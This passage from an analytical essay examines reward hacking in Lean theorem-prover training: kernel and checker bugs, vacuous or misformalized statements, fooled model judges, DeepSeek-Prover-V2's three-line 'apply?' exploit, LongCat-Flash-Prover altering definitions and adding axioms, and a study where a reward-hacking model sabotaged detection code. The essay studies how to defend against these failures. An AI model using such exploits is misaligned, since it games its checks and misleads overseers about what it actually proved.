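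The feedback test registers partial progress as a change in probability. If one submission in a million is a working exploit, the chance of seeing none in 819,200 submissions is about 0.44. If fixing a bug reduces the rate to one in ten million, the chance rises to about 0.92. But the rate depends on the prover and can change over time. Training can raise it again, because an exploit that succeeds on a false statement gets a large update.

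If we define the reward as the ideal checker, the hardening work has no effect on outer alignment. The reward was already fine in June, and the engineers have since brought the actual checker closer to it. The record supports this view more than one might expect. All eight bugs had a recognizable fix, and none made people reconsider what they wanted Lean to accept. Even the reference-counting bug is consistent with this view, since nobody would call an overflowing counter part of a specification.

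This view can lead to wrong predictions about training. A developer who used Lean 4.32.1 with comparator, and thought of the reward as "valid proofs get 1", would have been wrong about which prover scored highest, because that ideal rule leaves out the bug. If we describe the reward in order to predict what strong optimization produces, the description has to include the bug, even if it can be fixed within an hour of being reported.

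Hardening a checker helps most under the definition that relates a reward to a particular AI. By that definition, a checker is outer aligned for a given prover if the prover couldn't find its remaining bugs, so making exploits harder to find can be enough. OpenAI ran roughly this kind of test when it used its internal models to attack the kernel.

Passing by this standard also depends on keeping the checker up to date. Every public fix reveals where the hole was in earlier versions, and later models may train on the report. Lean 4.35.0 was in the Arena by mid-November, while the Riemann proof from the same month used 4.33.1. If a laboratory keeps an old version of Lean so that its results stay comparable, its reward may get easier to exploit with each public fix to later versions.

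## Who answers for a vacuous or misstated theorem?

A developer who always installs the newest version of Lean will still reward proofs of vacuous statements. Such a proof is logically correct, so a kernel that rejected it would have a bug. Comparator doesn't help either, because the mistake is in the trusted file that it compares submissions with.

People can reasonably disagree about where the fault lies. It may lie in the reward, which gives a point for a theorem that nobody wanted. It may lie in the statement set, because the same checker would have rewarded only useful proofs if given better statements. One can also hold that nothing went wrong, since the prover proved the statement it was given.

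### Where training statements come from

Experts can write formal statements by hand, but only slowly. For AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues had experts formalize about 2,500 problems, ranging from pre-algebra to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The prover needed far more, so they used autoformalization, in which a language model translates informal problems into a formal language.

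The AlphaProof team fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on English-to-Lean translations paired with written reasoning about how to produce them. They then trained it further on problems that had a trusted Lean version, keeping the attempts that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to that version on a small computing budget. The resulting translator turned roughly 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements.

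On 50 IMO problems, Lean experts judged 60% of single translations correct (81.3% for algebra and 33.3% for combinatorics). Making several translations of each problem improves the odds that at least one is right. If attempts were independent, all five of five translations would be wrong about 1% of the time at a 60% success rate, and 13% of the time at 33.3%. But the training program can't identify the correct translation, so it rewards a proof of any of them.

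Hubert and colleagues don't regard the wrong translations as a fault. They argue that each statement, "regardless of its fidelity to the original natural-language problem", is a valid problem that the prover can learn from. This is the best argument that nobody is to blame. AlphaProof's training used the statements as exercises, and experts translated the problems by hand at the 2024 IMO, where the meaning mattered. The argument is much weaker for a developer who wants to use the theorems for more than training.

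### How a translation goes wrong

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) checks all 488 problems in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of competition problems formalized by hand. In one problem, an infinite nest of square roots containing x equals 9, and the task is to find x, which is 72. The Lean version required only a proof that 9 = √(x + 9), which leaves out the last step of solving for x. Other Lean versions added assumptions that made the proof easier, or covered only non-negative numbers when the original problem covered all real numbers.

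Each added hypothesis reduces the number of cases that a theorem covers. Contradictory hypotheses, as in the toy example about a number below 3 and above 5, leave no cases at all.

A missing condition usually has the opposite effect. The theorem then covers cases in which it fails, and becomes unprovable.

A theorem can be misstated because a library definition behaves unexpectedly in edge cases. One miniF2F problem assumes that ∛r + 1/∛r = 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. Students learn that the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib defines fractional powers of negative numbers by way of the complex numbers, and its value for (−8)^(1/3) is 1. A negative r can therefore satisfy the hypothesis, but then r³ + 1/r³ is negative too and can't equal 5778. Ospanov and colleagues proved the counterexample in Lean. The faulty statement looks exactly like the original problem, so a reviewer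 who didn't know Mathlib's definition would probably approve it.

A changed quantifier is just as easy to overlook. Suppose a theorem claims that a function f has an upper bound:

∃ C ∀ n, f(n) ≤ C.

If the translator swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes

∀ n ∃ C, f(n) ≤ C,

which is true of every function, because C can be f(n) itself. A hard theorem has turned into one that a prover can prove in a line.

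### How common the errors are

Ospanov and colleagues found mismatches between the formal and informal statements for more than half of the 488 problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. Another team had recently reported repairing five. They sorted the most serious faults as follows:

| Fault in the Lean statement | Test set (244 problems) | Validation set (244 problems) |
|---|---|---|
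| Unprovable | 13 | 3 |
| Simplified | 40 | 48 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 36 |

Simplified statements outnumber unprovable ones by 169 to 16, and they are worse for a reward. With a sound checker, an unprovable statement only wastes computing time, while a simplified one lets the prover earn reward for proving the wrong theorem. The effect on scores can be large. A small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 29 of the 36 excessively simplified problems in the validation set, but only 17 after correction.

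Ospanov and colleagues also ran complete pipelines, in which one model translated each problem and another proved the result. With a translator from the Kimina project and the prover Goedel-V2, 77.5% of the test problems ended in an accepted proof, but only 49.2% did when proofs of oversimplified versions were not counted. On the corrected benchmark, the same two models scored 74.2% with those proofs counted and 69.7% without them, so better statements removed most of the gap. They remark that under the more generous scoring, which they suspect is the usual one, "simplification is rewarded and encouraged".

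Machine translation adds its own errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured what share of each system's Lean statements compiled and what share also passed a test of faithfulness. The second share was lower for every system, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The paper's own agent, which could use tools such as Lean's error messages, had the widest gap, with 87.2% of its statements compiling and 57.7% also passing. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of statements that failed the faithfulness test. This is what one would expect if Lean's feedback helps a model write valid Lean but doesn't help it preserve the intended meaning.

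### Easier than the question: the Erdős problems

In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who wrote up the problem for the site, discussed the proof in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. He confirmed that it correctly answered a question Erdős had asked. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one, which Erdős published in two problem collections in 1997. The proof appears to have no bearing on the harder version, which comes from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three co-authors.

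Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explains that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result, Brown's criterion. Dropping a hypothesis normally makes a theorem harder to prove, because the theorem has to cover more cases, but it can make one easier if the hypothesis limited what a solution could use.

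Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, called the Lean statement a faithful formalization of a strengthening of the conjecture on the website. He and Tao can both be right, since the website's text was already easier than the 1996 question. The translation, the proof and the kernel's check were all correct. If there was a mistake, it was Erdős's, and even that is uncertain. Bloom speculates that Erdős miswrote the problem in 1997. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom takes as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. In that case, Erdős may have meant what he wrote.

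Problem 728 was even vaguer. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording left Erdős's intent unclear when people began working on the problem with AI. Aristotle produced a formal proof in January 2026, starting from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Someone had to choose a reading of the problem before anyone could judge whether the Lean statement was faithful.

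These doubts matter more when a prover attempts hundreds of open problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open Erdős problems and resolved 9. They also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that humans checked the results at the end and that the agents were effective at catching flawed formalizations.

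The low success rate helps explain why the human check is necessary. Suppose that 3% of the 353 formal statements, or about 11, were accidentally easy. A strong prover would resolve most of those and very few of the real open problems. Even though 97% of the statements were fine, perhaps half of the accepted proofs would be worthless.

### Testing for contradictions

A statement can be written as "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)", where H stands for all the hypotheses. The filter that Xin and colleagues used for DeepSeek-Prover tries to prove that H(x) is never true, so it misses any contradiction in the hypotheses that the filtering model can't prove.

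A developer could instead require a witness, a particular x for which H(x) holds. One example proves that the hypotheses are consistent. But a witness may be harder to find than a proof of the theorem. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and mathematicians have proved many facts about odd perfect numbers without knowing whether any exist. If none do, all of these theorems are vacuous, even though nobody misstated them. A training program that required witnesses would reject them.

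Neither test catches a misformalized statement whose hypotheses are consistent. The theorem with the swapped quantifiers would pass both.

### Rewarding disproofs

AlphaProof's training program chose at random whether the prover should try to prove or disprove each statement. Once the prover had disproved a statement, the program never used it again. The prover could therefore earn a reward for validly disproving a false statement, but only for the first disproof.

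Vacuous statements cannot be disproved, but the program partly dealt with the easy ones by giving less priority to statements the prover had mastered. After twelve proofs in a row, a statement's selection weight fell to a thousandth of that of a statement with mixed results. A vacuous statement with an obvious contradiction would soon almost disappear from training, but one with a well-hidden contradiction that the prover found only sometimes would keep its full weight.

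Disproofs can also help catch misstated open problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) lets its agents either prove or disprove conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, as Nexus does. A quick disproof of a conjecture that experts believe is a good reason to reread the formal statement. During training, however, nobody rereads it. A designer who wants proofs of informal theorems gains nothing from a disproof of a bad translation, even though the disproof is valid and the prover is rewarded for it.

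### Asking a model whether the meaning survived

A more direct remedy is to compare the formal statement with the informal one. In back-translation, one model translates the Lean into English without seeing the original, and another compares the two English versions. The original is hidden because a model that has seen it may read the intended meaning into the Lean.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses this method alongside a direct comparison of the Lean with the textbook. In both cases, the judge asks whether the Lean statement implies the textbook's and whether the textbook's implies the Lean statement:

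- If both implications hold, the translation is faithful.
- If only the Lean statement implies the textbook's, it is stronger, which the audit accepts.
- If the Lean statement doesn't imply the textbook's, the audit generally classes it as different. This includes Lean statements that extra hypotheses have weakened.

Implication alone would be a poor test, because in ordinary logic any two true statements, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem, imply each other. The audit therefore also requires the statements to be similar in meaning, which solves the problem as far as the judge can recognize similarity.

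The same point may apply to how Hubert and colleagues chose practice examples for their translator. AlphaProof had to prove that the new Lean statement and the trusted one were equal, and one of Lean's standard axioms makes equivalent propositions equal. In principle, a vacuous translation could pass if AlphaProof proved both statements separately. The small computing budget presumably made this difficult only for hard problems.

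Back-translation can also miss a contradiction between hypotheses, as it did for Mei and Douglas, because each hypothesis may look like a plausible translation on its own.

### A judge that can be fooled

Developers can use a model's judgment to clean the statement set before training, or they can put it in the reward. If q is the informal problem and J(q, s) is 1 when the judge accepts s as a translation of q, the reward for a statement and its proof becomes

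R(s, p) × J(q, s).

This puts a fallible judge back into the reward, and an optimal policy will use the judge's mistakes wherever they help.

Ospanov and colleagues provide some evidence of how this happens. They compared a model judge that used back-translation with Lean experts, on the translations that two models wrote for the original miniF2F test set:

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the model judge | Accepted by people |
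|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge was stricter than the experts when there was one attempt, but more lenient when there were 128. The extra attempts raised Kimina's score by about 40 points according to the judge and by 2.5 according to the experts. The comparison is not entirely fair, because with 128 attempts the experts read only the first translation that compiled, and they might have found a better one among the rest.

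Still, a simple calculation shows why many attempts are dangerous. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations. If a model writes 128 independent bad translations of the same problem, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is

1 − 0.97¹²⁸ ≈ 0.98.

Reinforcement learning adds to this pressure, because it makes the accepted translations more likely in the next round.

*MathForm* (2026), a system for translating mathematics into Lean, includes such a judge in its reward. It uses the same prompt to validate its training data, score meaning during training and evaluate the results. If the same model answers the prompt each time, the evaluation will also miss any kind of mistake that the translator learns to get past the judge during training, so the reported accuracy could rise while the translations get worse.

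*Sage* separates the two jobs better. One semantic test guides corrections while the system searches for a translation, and an independent model judges the final version. The judge answers several times, and the translation passes only if every answer is favorable. Repetition removes random errors but does little about systematic ones, since a model that misunderstands Mathlib's cube root will probably misunderstand it every time.

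Human review catches some of these mistakes, but it can't keep up with the scale of training. If an expert needed one minute for each of AlphaProof's 80 million statements, reviewing them all would take about 670 working years of 2,000 hours. People can instead read a sample to estimate the error rate, or read only the statements behind important results. The second approach takes little time on open problems, because the checker rejects nearly everything and leaves few statements to read. In the thread on problem 124, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to do this kind of check before anyone celebrated.

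### When the prover writes the statement

So far, someone else has supplied the statements to prove. A system that takes an informal problem and returns both a formal statement and a proof can choose what it proves. If the checker's verdict is the whole reward, the system can answer every problem with the proposition True, which has a one-word proof. No honest policy can score higher, and an honest policy scores lower whenever it fails to prove the real theorem.

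Adding a judge rules out `True`, since nobody would accept it as a translation of anything. A vacuous statement is harder to detect because it can contain every object and condition from the original, plus one assumption that conflicts with the rest.

Suppose the judge accepts the faithful translation of a problem 95% of the time, and the prover can prove it in 10% of attempts. The expected reward is 0.095. If the judge accepts a vacuous version 30% of the time and the prover can always prove it, the expected reward is 0.30. The faithful version earns more only if the prover succeeds on it in more than about 32% of attempts. The incentive to submit a vacuous statement is therefore greatest for weak provers and hard problems, whereas a kernel bug is mainly a risk with provers strong enough to find it. A stronger prover may also get better at writing vacuous statements that the judge accepts.

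Freedom to write definitions has the same effect, even if the theorem itself can't change. A twin prime is a prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. Consider this definition:

```
def IsTwinPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime ∧ p % 2 = 0
```

The last condition requires p to be even. The only even prime is 2, and 2 + 2 is not prime, so no number satisfies the definition. Changing the final 0 to a 1 would fix it. As written, the definition lets a prover prove any claim about all twin primes, with a theorem that looks correct. A reviewer therefore has to read the definitions as carefully as the theorem, and a training program has to prevent the prover from changing them.

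A prover can safely write its own intermediate steps if the final theorem is fixed. Nexus fills gaps in a given Lean file, and *OEIS Open* reports that Nexus's most capable agent develops a population of incomplete proofs. Because the checker can't measure how good an incomplete proof is, other models rank these proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. A bad ranking wastes computing time, but the search ends only with a complete proof that passes validation. A vacuous lemma doesn't help complete the proof, since nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

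Similarly, in AlphaProof's final stage, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of a hard problem, and the prover trains on them before returning to the original. The program checks the variants only for valid syntax, so some may well be vacuous. But the prover doesn't choose the variants, and success still means proving the original.

A developer who rewarded a model for inventing theorems would lose that protection. Rewarding difficulty wouldn't restore it. Suppose the developer tried to exclude trivial statements by giving the highest reward to those that a separate prover could prove about half the time. A vacuous statement would get the highest reward if the prover found the contradiction in its hypotheses about half the time, so the reward would favor contradictions that are moderately hard to find.

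### Where the definitions put the fault

Several of the definitions test a checker and a set of statements together, so a failure alone doesn't show which of the two is at fault. The answer depends on which one the definition treats as fixed. The table assumes that the checker has no bugs and that the reward is only its verdict.

| Definition | Someone else wrote the vacuous statement | The prover wrote it |
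|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's | The reward, if the literal prover is unaligned; otherwise nobody | The reward |
| Feedback test | The reward, if a vacuous proof is a bad output; otherwise nobody | The same |
| Best-policy test | The statement set, if the literal prover is unaligned; otherwise nobody | The reward |
| Correlated proxies | Nobody | The reward |
| Designer's intent: a true formal statement | Nobody | Nobody |
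| Designer's intent: the informal theorem | The specification, including its statements | The specification |

A developer can't fix every statement that Hubinger's definition covers in advance, so if the literal prover is unaligned, the developer's only option is to change the reward. For Hilton's best-policy test, replacing the vacuous statements in the training set is enough.

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, vacuous statements in a fixed set never make a bug-free checker hackable. As in the worked example, every optimal prover still proves all the faithful statements that have proofs. But if the prover writes its own statements, it can earn full reward from the checker by proving only vacuous ones. Its true reward is then zero, which is lower than the base prover's if the base prover ever proved an intended theorem.

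Definitions based on intent also have to settle whose intent counts. Harmonic's engineers may have wanted a proof of the problem on the website, which they got, but that proof is no use to someone who cares about the 1996 question. The designers of a training program rarely write its problems, so a reward can match their intention exactly and still miss what a problem's author meant.

A designer who wants only true formal statements would object to neither column of the table. This is reasonable when someone else chooses the statements. If the prover chooses them, it could satisfy this designer with a million proofs of True.

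## Do trained provers find the exploits?

A reward can fail Hubinger's definition because of a submission that no prover ever makes. Such a failure matters to a developer only if training moves real provers toward policies that exploit the checker, and people disagree about how readily it does. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, takes a similar view in the 2025 thread *A more robust RL pipeline?* and expects a constant arms race, because a model that explores enough will find whatever flaw its checker has. Jason Rute, an AI researcher at Mistral, replied in the same thread that good checking standards would make such problems rare, apart from ingenious exploits such as true kernel bugs.

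The best-documented case is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and it gives some support to both sides.

### A proof that the kernel never saw

DeepSeek released the prover at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each can reason in writing before it proves a theorem or go straight to Lean code. Ren and colleagues reported that the large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. To their surprise, the small model, working without written reasoning, solved 13 problems that the large one had missed. They presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which turns the size of a set into a natural number, and this seemed to help it with problems about finite sets.

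Lean users began to doubt this within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Wang Jingting pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used the tactic `apply?` and proved nothing else of substance. This tactic searches the library for lemmas that might fit the current goal and prints suggestions for the user. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap as `sorry` does. Another user ran the first sample proof through a different checking server, which reported a `sorry`. A search of DeepSeek's released solutions to miniF2F then found a third case.

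DeepSeek's checker had accepted all three. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause, and the Lean developer Kim Morrison helped to reduce it to three lines:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used, compiles this file without an error or a warning. Four things happen:

1. `Type _` leaves Lean to work out which level of its type hierarchy is meant. Nothing in the theorem's statement settles this, so the proof contains an error that Lean will detect later. `Cardinal.toNat` can cause the same error.
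2. `apply?` finds no lemma that closes the goal and inserts a "synthetic" `sorry`. Any part of Lean that does this is supposed to log an error first, but `apply?` didn't.
3. Lean detects the error about levels. The message happens to contain the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean suppresses it, as if the user had already seen the original error.
4. The error still stops Lean from processing the theorem. Lean never adds the theorem to its environment, the record of accepted declarations, and never reaches the step that would warn about `sorry`.

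The kernel accepted nothing false, because it never received the theorem. Morrison classed the problem as a user interface bug, not a soundness bug. A later theorem that uses `f` fails, since Lean doesn't recognize the name. The proofs of False that people found in 2026 differ in that a prover could have cited them repeatedly.

However, it did not affect the reward. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that version's verifier relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should use the same mechanism. If so, a submission earned its point when Lean reported nothing wrong.

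Other common checks would have missed the trick too. Lean's editor showed no problem, and lean4checker passed the file because there was no theorem in it to replay. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) explains that asking Lean for the theorem's axioms would have exposed the trick, but only by accident, because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist.

A newer version of Lean, 4.13.0, would have prevented all this, because a change in the order of its checks made it report the error. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the version current at the time, and the developers fixed it for 4.20.0.

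### How much did the prover gain?

The large model gained very little from the bug. DeepSeek had released solutions to 439 miniF2F problems, and users who checked them found only one that depended on it. That problem was in the validation set, so the headline test score didn't change. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran the large model's 49 proofs through SafeVerify, and all of them passed. He then lowered the score to 47, but only because two of the formal statements were much easier than they should have been.

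The small model's surprising result held up less well. In a revised version of the paper, Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems.

Its original scores already looked odd. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the models solved the following numbers of PutnamBench problems:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
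| 7 billion parameters | 23 | 11 |
| 671 billion parameters | 16 | 49 |

Written reasoning helped the large model a great deal, but the small model did twice as well without it. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a Lean proof search tool, suggests that the small model might have learned to exploit `apply?` while the large one had not. The tool bans the tactic by default. Zhu at first thought the combination of `apply?` and an unresolved type level was a coincidence, but he changed his mind because the small model had introduced `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue".

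### What the training contributed

The finished small model submitted the exploit, and DeepSeek's evaluation accepted it. It is less certain whether the exploit also earned rewards during training, because DeepSeek has not published its training logs.

The miniF2F case offers the best clue. Ren and colleagues collected their validation results during training ("throughout the curriculum learning process"), then gave the large model extra attempts at the unsolved problems. They originally reported solving all 18 problems in the category that contains the faulty proof, none of them through the extra attempts. The revised paper reports 17. So the checker probably accepted the faulty proof during training.

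If the prover used the exploit during training, the proof probably became training data. DeepSeek trained the mode without written reasoning by expert iteration. In each round, the current prover attempts problems that earlier rounds left unsolved, and the developers fine-tune the next prover on the proofs Lean accepts. Training on such proofs would also explain why the exploit was most visible in that mode. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with 0-or-1 rewards mainly to improve the other mode. People who cite the case as an exploit learned through reinforcement learning may therefore have the method slightly wrong, although both methods favor whatever the checker accepts.

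We also can't tell much from this case about what the model was trying to do. Rute notes that nobody in the discussion had seen its reasoning for these proofs, and that it may have treated `apply?` as a legitimate step. People often use the tactic while writing proofs. A prover could copy that habit, receive a reward for it and repeat it without representing anything as cheating.

### Provers that missed the bug, and provers that found others

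DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 also learned by reinforcement learning from Lean's verdicts, and Ren and colleagues tested V2 in the same environment, with the same version of Lean. The loophole was presumably there for V1.5 too, and using it would have raised the reward, but Xin had not seen `apply?` in any proof that V1.5 generated. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' claim that trained provers will find "any" such loophole is therefore too strong, at least for runs of realistic length.

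*LongCat-Flash-Prover* provides clearer evidence that a prover can learn exploits during reinforcement learning. Its developers at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, report that the pass rate surged at around step 80 because of reward hacking. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes submissions in which the model altered the theorem's definition, and others in which it added its own axioms to get past the Lean server. These exploits did not rely on `apply?`, since the server ran Lean 4.15. The developers repaired the reward and resumed training.

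This is the developers' own account of a single run, but it is more direct than the evidence on DeepSeek because they saw the pass rate jump during training. One would also expect a sudden jump if a prover found a trick that worked on many statements at once, whereas ordinary progress in mathematics tends to be more gradual.

Some other cases are milder. Rute recalls that an earlier prover, Graph2Tac, used an axiom that amounted to False, which its developers had not thought to exclude. GasStationManager found that 11 of the published miniF2F solutions by Kimina-Prover, another model trained on Lean's feedback, used `native_decide`. This tactic runs compiled code and trusts the answer, so it can prove False if misused. In the one example that GasStationManager describes in detail, the prover only used it to count the elements of a small set. This shortcut gave a true result, and whether it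 counts as an exploit depends on what the developers meant to allow.

The revised DeepSeek paper also gives an example where the prover took advantage of contradictory hypotheses in a benchmark problem. This isn't an exploit as defined here, because the proof was valid.

None of these provers appears to have broken the kernel. De Moura has said that AI systems trained on Lean sometimes try to cheat, but that doesn't mean they succeed. OpenAI's models found real kernel bugs in 2026, but von Hippel pointed out that it is unclear whether they found any of them while hacking a reward. If OpenAI published the answer, it would do more to settle this disagreement than any of the cases above.

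### Why failure makes exploits attractive

A simple model helps to explain why one prover learns an exploit and another doesn't. For a given statement, let h be the share of a prover's submissions that are honest proofs and e the share that are working exploits. Both earn 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average reward is h + e. Suppose that training makes each kind of submission grow or shrink in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average:

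h′ = h(1 − h − e) and e′ = e(1 − h − e),

where the prime stands for the rate of change. Honest proofs and exploits then grow by the same factor, and the ratio e/h never changes. In the long run one of the two always appears, and exploits make up e/(h + e) of all submissions, with h and e taken at their starting values.

Suppose that one submission in a million is an exploit at the start:

| Statement | Honest proofs at the start | Exploits at the start | Exploits in the long run |
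|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 600,000 |
| Hard | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1% |
| False | None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% |

The checker has the same bug in every row, but the trained prover rarely uses the exploit on the easy statement and always uses it on the false one. So giving exploits and honest proofs the same reward is fairly harmless when honest proofs are common before training, and much more harmful when they are rare.

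Real training differs from this model in two ways. First, training can strengthen an exploit only after the prover has submitted it. With 32 candidates per statement, an exploit that occurs once in a million submissions will usually not appear on a given statement. Second, a neural network uses the same weights for every statement. If it learns an exploit on false statements, it will probably submit that exploit more often on hard ones too. A short trick that works everywhere is also easier to learn than 700 different proofs. So once a prover has learned an exploit on any statement, the table makes easy and hard statements look safer than they are.

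### How a pipeline can seek out its own weak spots

The choice of training problems affects h, and DeepSeek's choices may have made the exploit more attractive. For reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues kept only challenging problems that the fine-tuned model could solve. If the checker is sound, this filter removes every false statement. If the checker has a bug that the model can already use, the filter keeps false statements that the model occasionally "solves", because they appear to be challenging but solvable.

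Expert iteration has a similar weakness, because it keeps retrying problems that honest attempts have failed to solve. DeepSeek's pipeline also had a general-purpose model break hard theorems into smaller goals, and a model can easily propose a false goal. Auguste Poiroux suggested in the forum thread that `apply?` may have been the prover's only way to get past such a goal.

The faulty miniF2F proof fits this explanation well. The theorem, which is true, says that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. The proof relied on the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but the prover submitted `apply?` where it should have proved that inequality. GasStationManager called this a failed attempt at a true claim. But Zhu noticed that the prover had written the exponent 1/m with division of natural numbers, which rounds down, so for two numbers the exponent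 is 0 instead of 1/2. If both numbers are 0, the step becomes 0 ≥ 0⁰, which is false because 0⁰ equals 1 in Lean. The prover therefore could not have completed the proof honestly without going back to correct that step.

### Which exploits a prover can reach

The DeepSeek exploit was easy to find by chance, because it needed one ordinary tactic and one library function that both occur in text written by people. Zhu remarked that a model only has to write `apply?` once to find it. That slightly understates the difficulty, because `apply?` alone produces the usual warning about `sorry`, so the prover also needed the error about type levels. This may be why it didn't use the trick more often, although another user's explanation was that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model long enough.

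Most of the kernel bugs from 2026 are much harder to reach. The Collatz bug, for example, needed metaprogramming, according to de Moura's postmortem. A prover that writes ordinary tactic proofs would be very unlikely to try that by chance.

Programs that accept whole files are more exposed to exploits. One forum user showed how a submission could redefine the notation for square roots so that Lean accepted 2 = √2. SafeVerify caught this because the statement Lean had proved didn't match the one in the reference file. Zhu thought a model was very unlikely to go further and take control of the checking program, since it wouldn't have seen that in its training data. Alex Meiburg disagreed. He argued that a large language model has certainly seen Lean code that communicates with the operating system, and that it might start by calling another program for a harmless calculation. Nobody in the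 thread had seen a prover do this, but Meiburg's route seems plausible because each step could earn a reward before the model did anything that looked like an attack.

### Catching an exploit before the prover learns it

GasStationManager proposes adding "canaries", statements that the developers know to be false, to the training set. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it must have a bug. A variant includes both a statement and its negation to see whether the prover "proves" both. A training program like AlphaProof's, in which the prover attempts both proofs and disproofs, could run the second test with almost no extra work.

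Rute doubts that canaries would catch everything, because a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false. It may well try a false statement that looks true, so the canaries would have to be plausible, like the flawed inequality in the miniF2F proof. GasStationManager worries that developers who discard every model a canary catches may end up selecting models that avoid canaries.

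Based on the table above, the program should also give no reward for canaries and should stop the run when the checker accepts one. A canary has no honest proof, so rewarding a "proof" of one would teach the exploit faster than rewarding a proof of any other statement in the set.

GasStationManager also tested whether a language model could act as a second reader. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both spotted the `apply?` line in the faulty miniF2F proof, but they also rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. Two proofs are a tiny sample, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes than these older ones. Still, a reader that wrongly rejects unusual proofs would make the prover less likely to find them.

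A simpler remedy is to use the strictest available checker from the beginning. Rute suggested a compromise in which training uses a fast checker and developers run a more rigorous one periodically and on all final results. This protects published scores, but it doesn't fully protect the model, since the reward still comes from the fast checker. By the time a periodic check finds an exploit, training may have rewarded it for thousands of steps. GasStationManager's advice, to put the safest possible checking into the training loop and accept slower training, seems better for protecting the model. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites the DeepSeek case and also calls for kernel-level audits, but its own experiments take their reward from a compilation server that reports errors and any use of `sorry`.

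### Does cheating on proofs spread to other behavior?

Rewarding an exploit could change how the model behaves elsewhere. This is a larger worry than bad proofs, which developers could throw away. The main evidence that this happens comes from programming.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training program that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a success signal, so the tests never ran. The model learned to cheat, and its behavior on unrelated tests worsened at about the same time. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried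 to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also reasoned deceptively in about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals.

The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Recontextualization rests on a related idea. These results suggest that the damage depends less on the rewarded act than on whether the model treats the act as breaking the rules. If it does, it may learn to break rules more generally.

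It is hard to say how far this applies to provers. The programming tricks were blatant, and the researchers had described them to the model beforehand. `apply?` is a normal tactic, and a prover that used it as one might learn nothing about deception. The prover that added its own axioms to get past the Lean server is more worrying, because that is harder to read as an innocent mistake. A small model that writes only Lean also has few opportunities to misbehave elsewhere, while a general-purpose model trained on proofs and many other tasks has plenty. The Lean users who investigated DeepSeek-Prover-V2 examined only its proofs, so their findings don't show whether it misbehaved elsewhere.

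### What the record favors

The optimal policy poorly predicts what these provers did. On Lean 4.9.0, the three-line trick could have "proved" almost every problem in PutnamBench, but the small model solved only 23. DeepSeek's checker would still have failed Hubinger's definition before anyone trained on it, and that warning would have been right. But the same warning would have applied to V1.5, which seems never to have used the bug.

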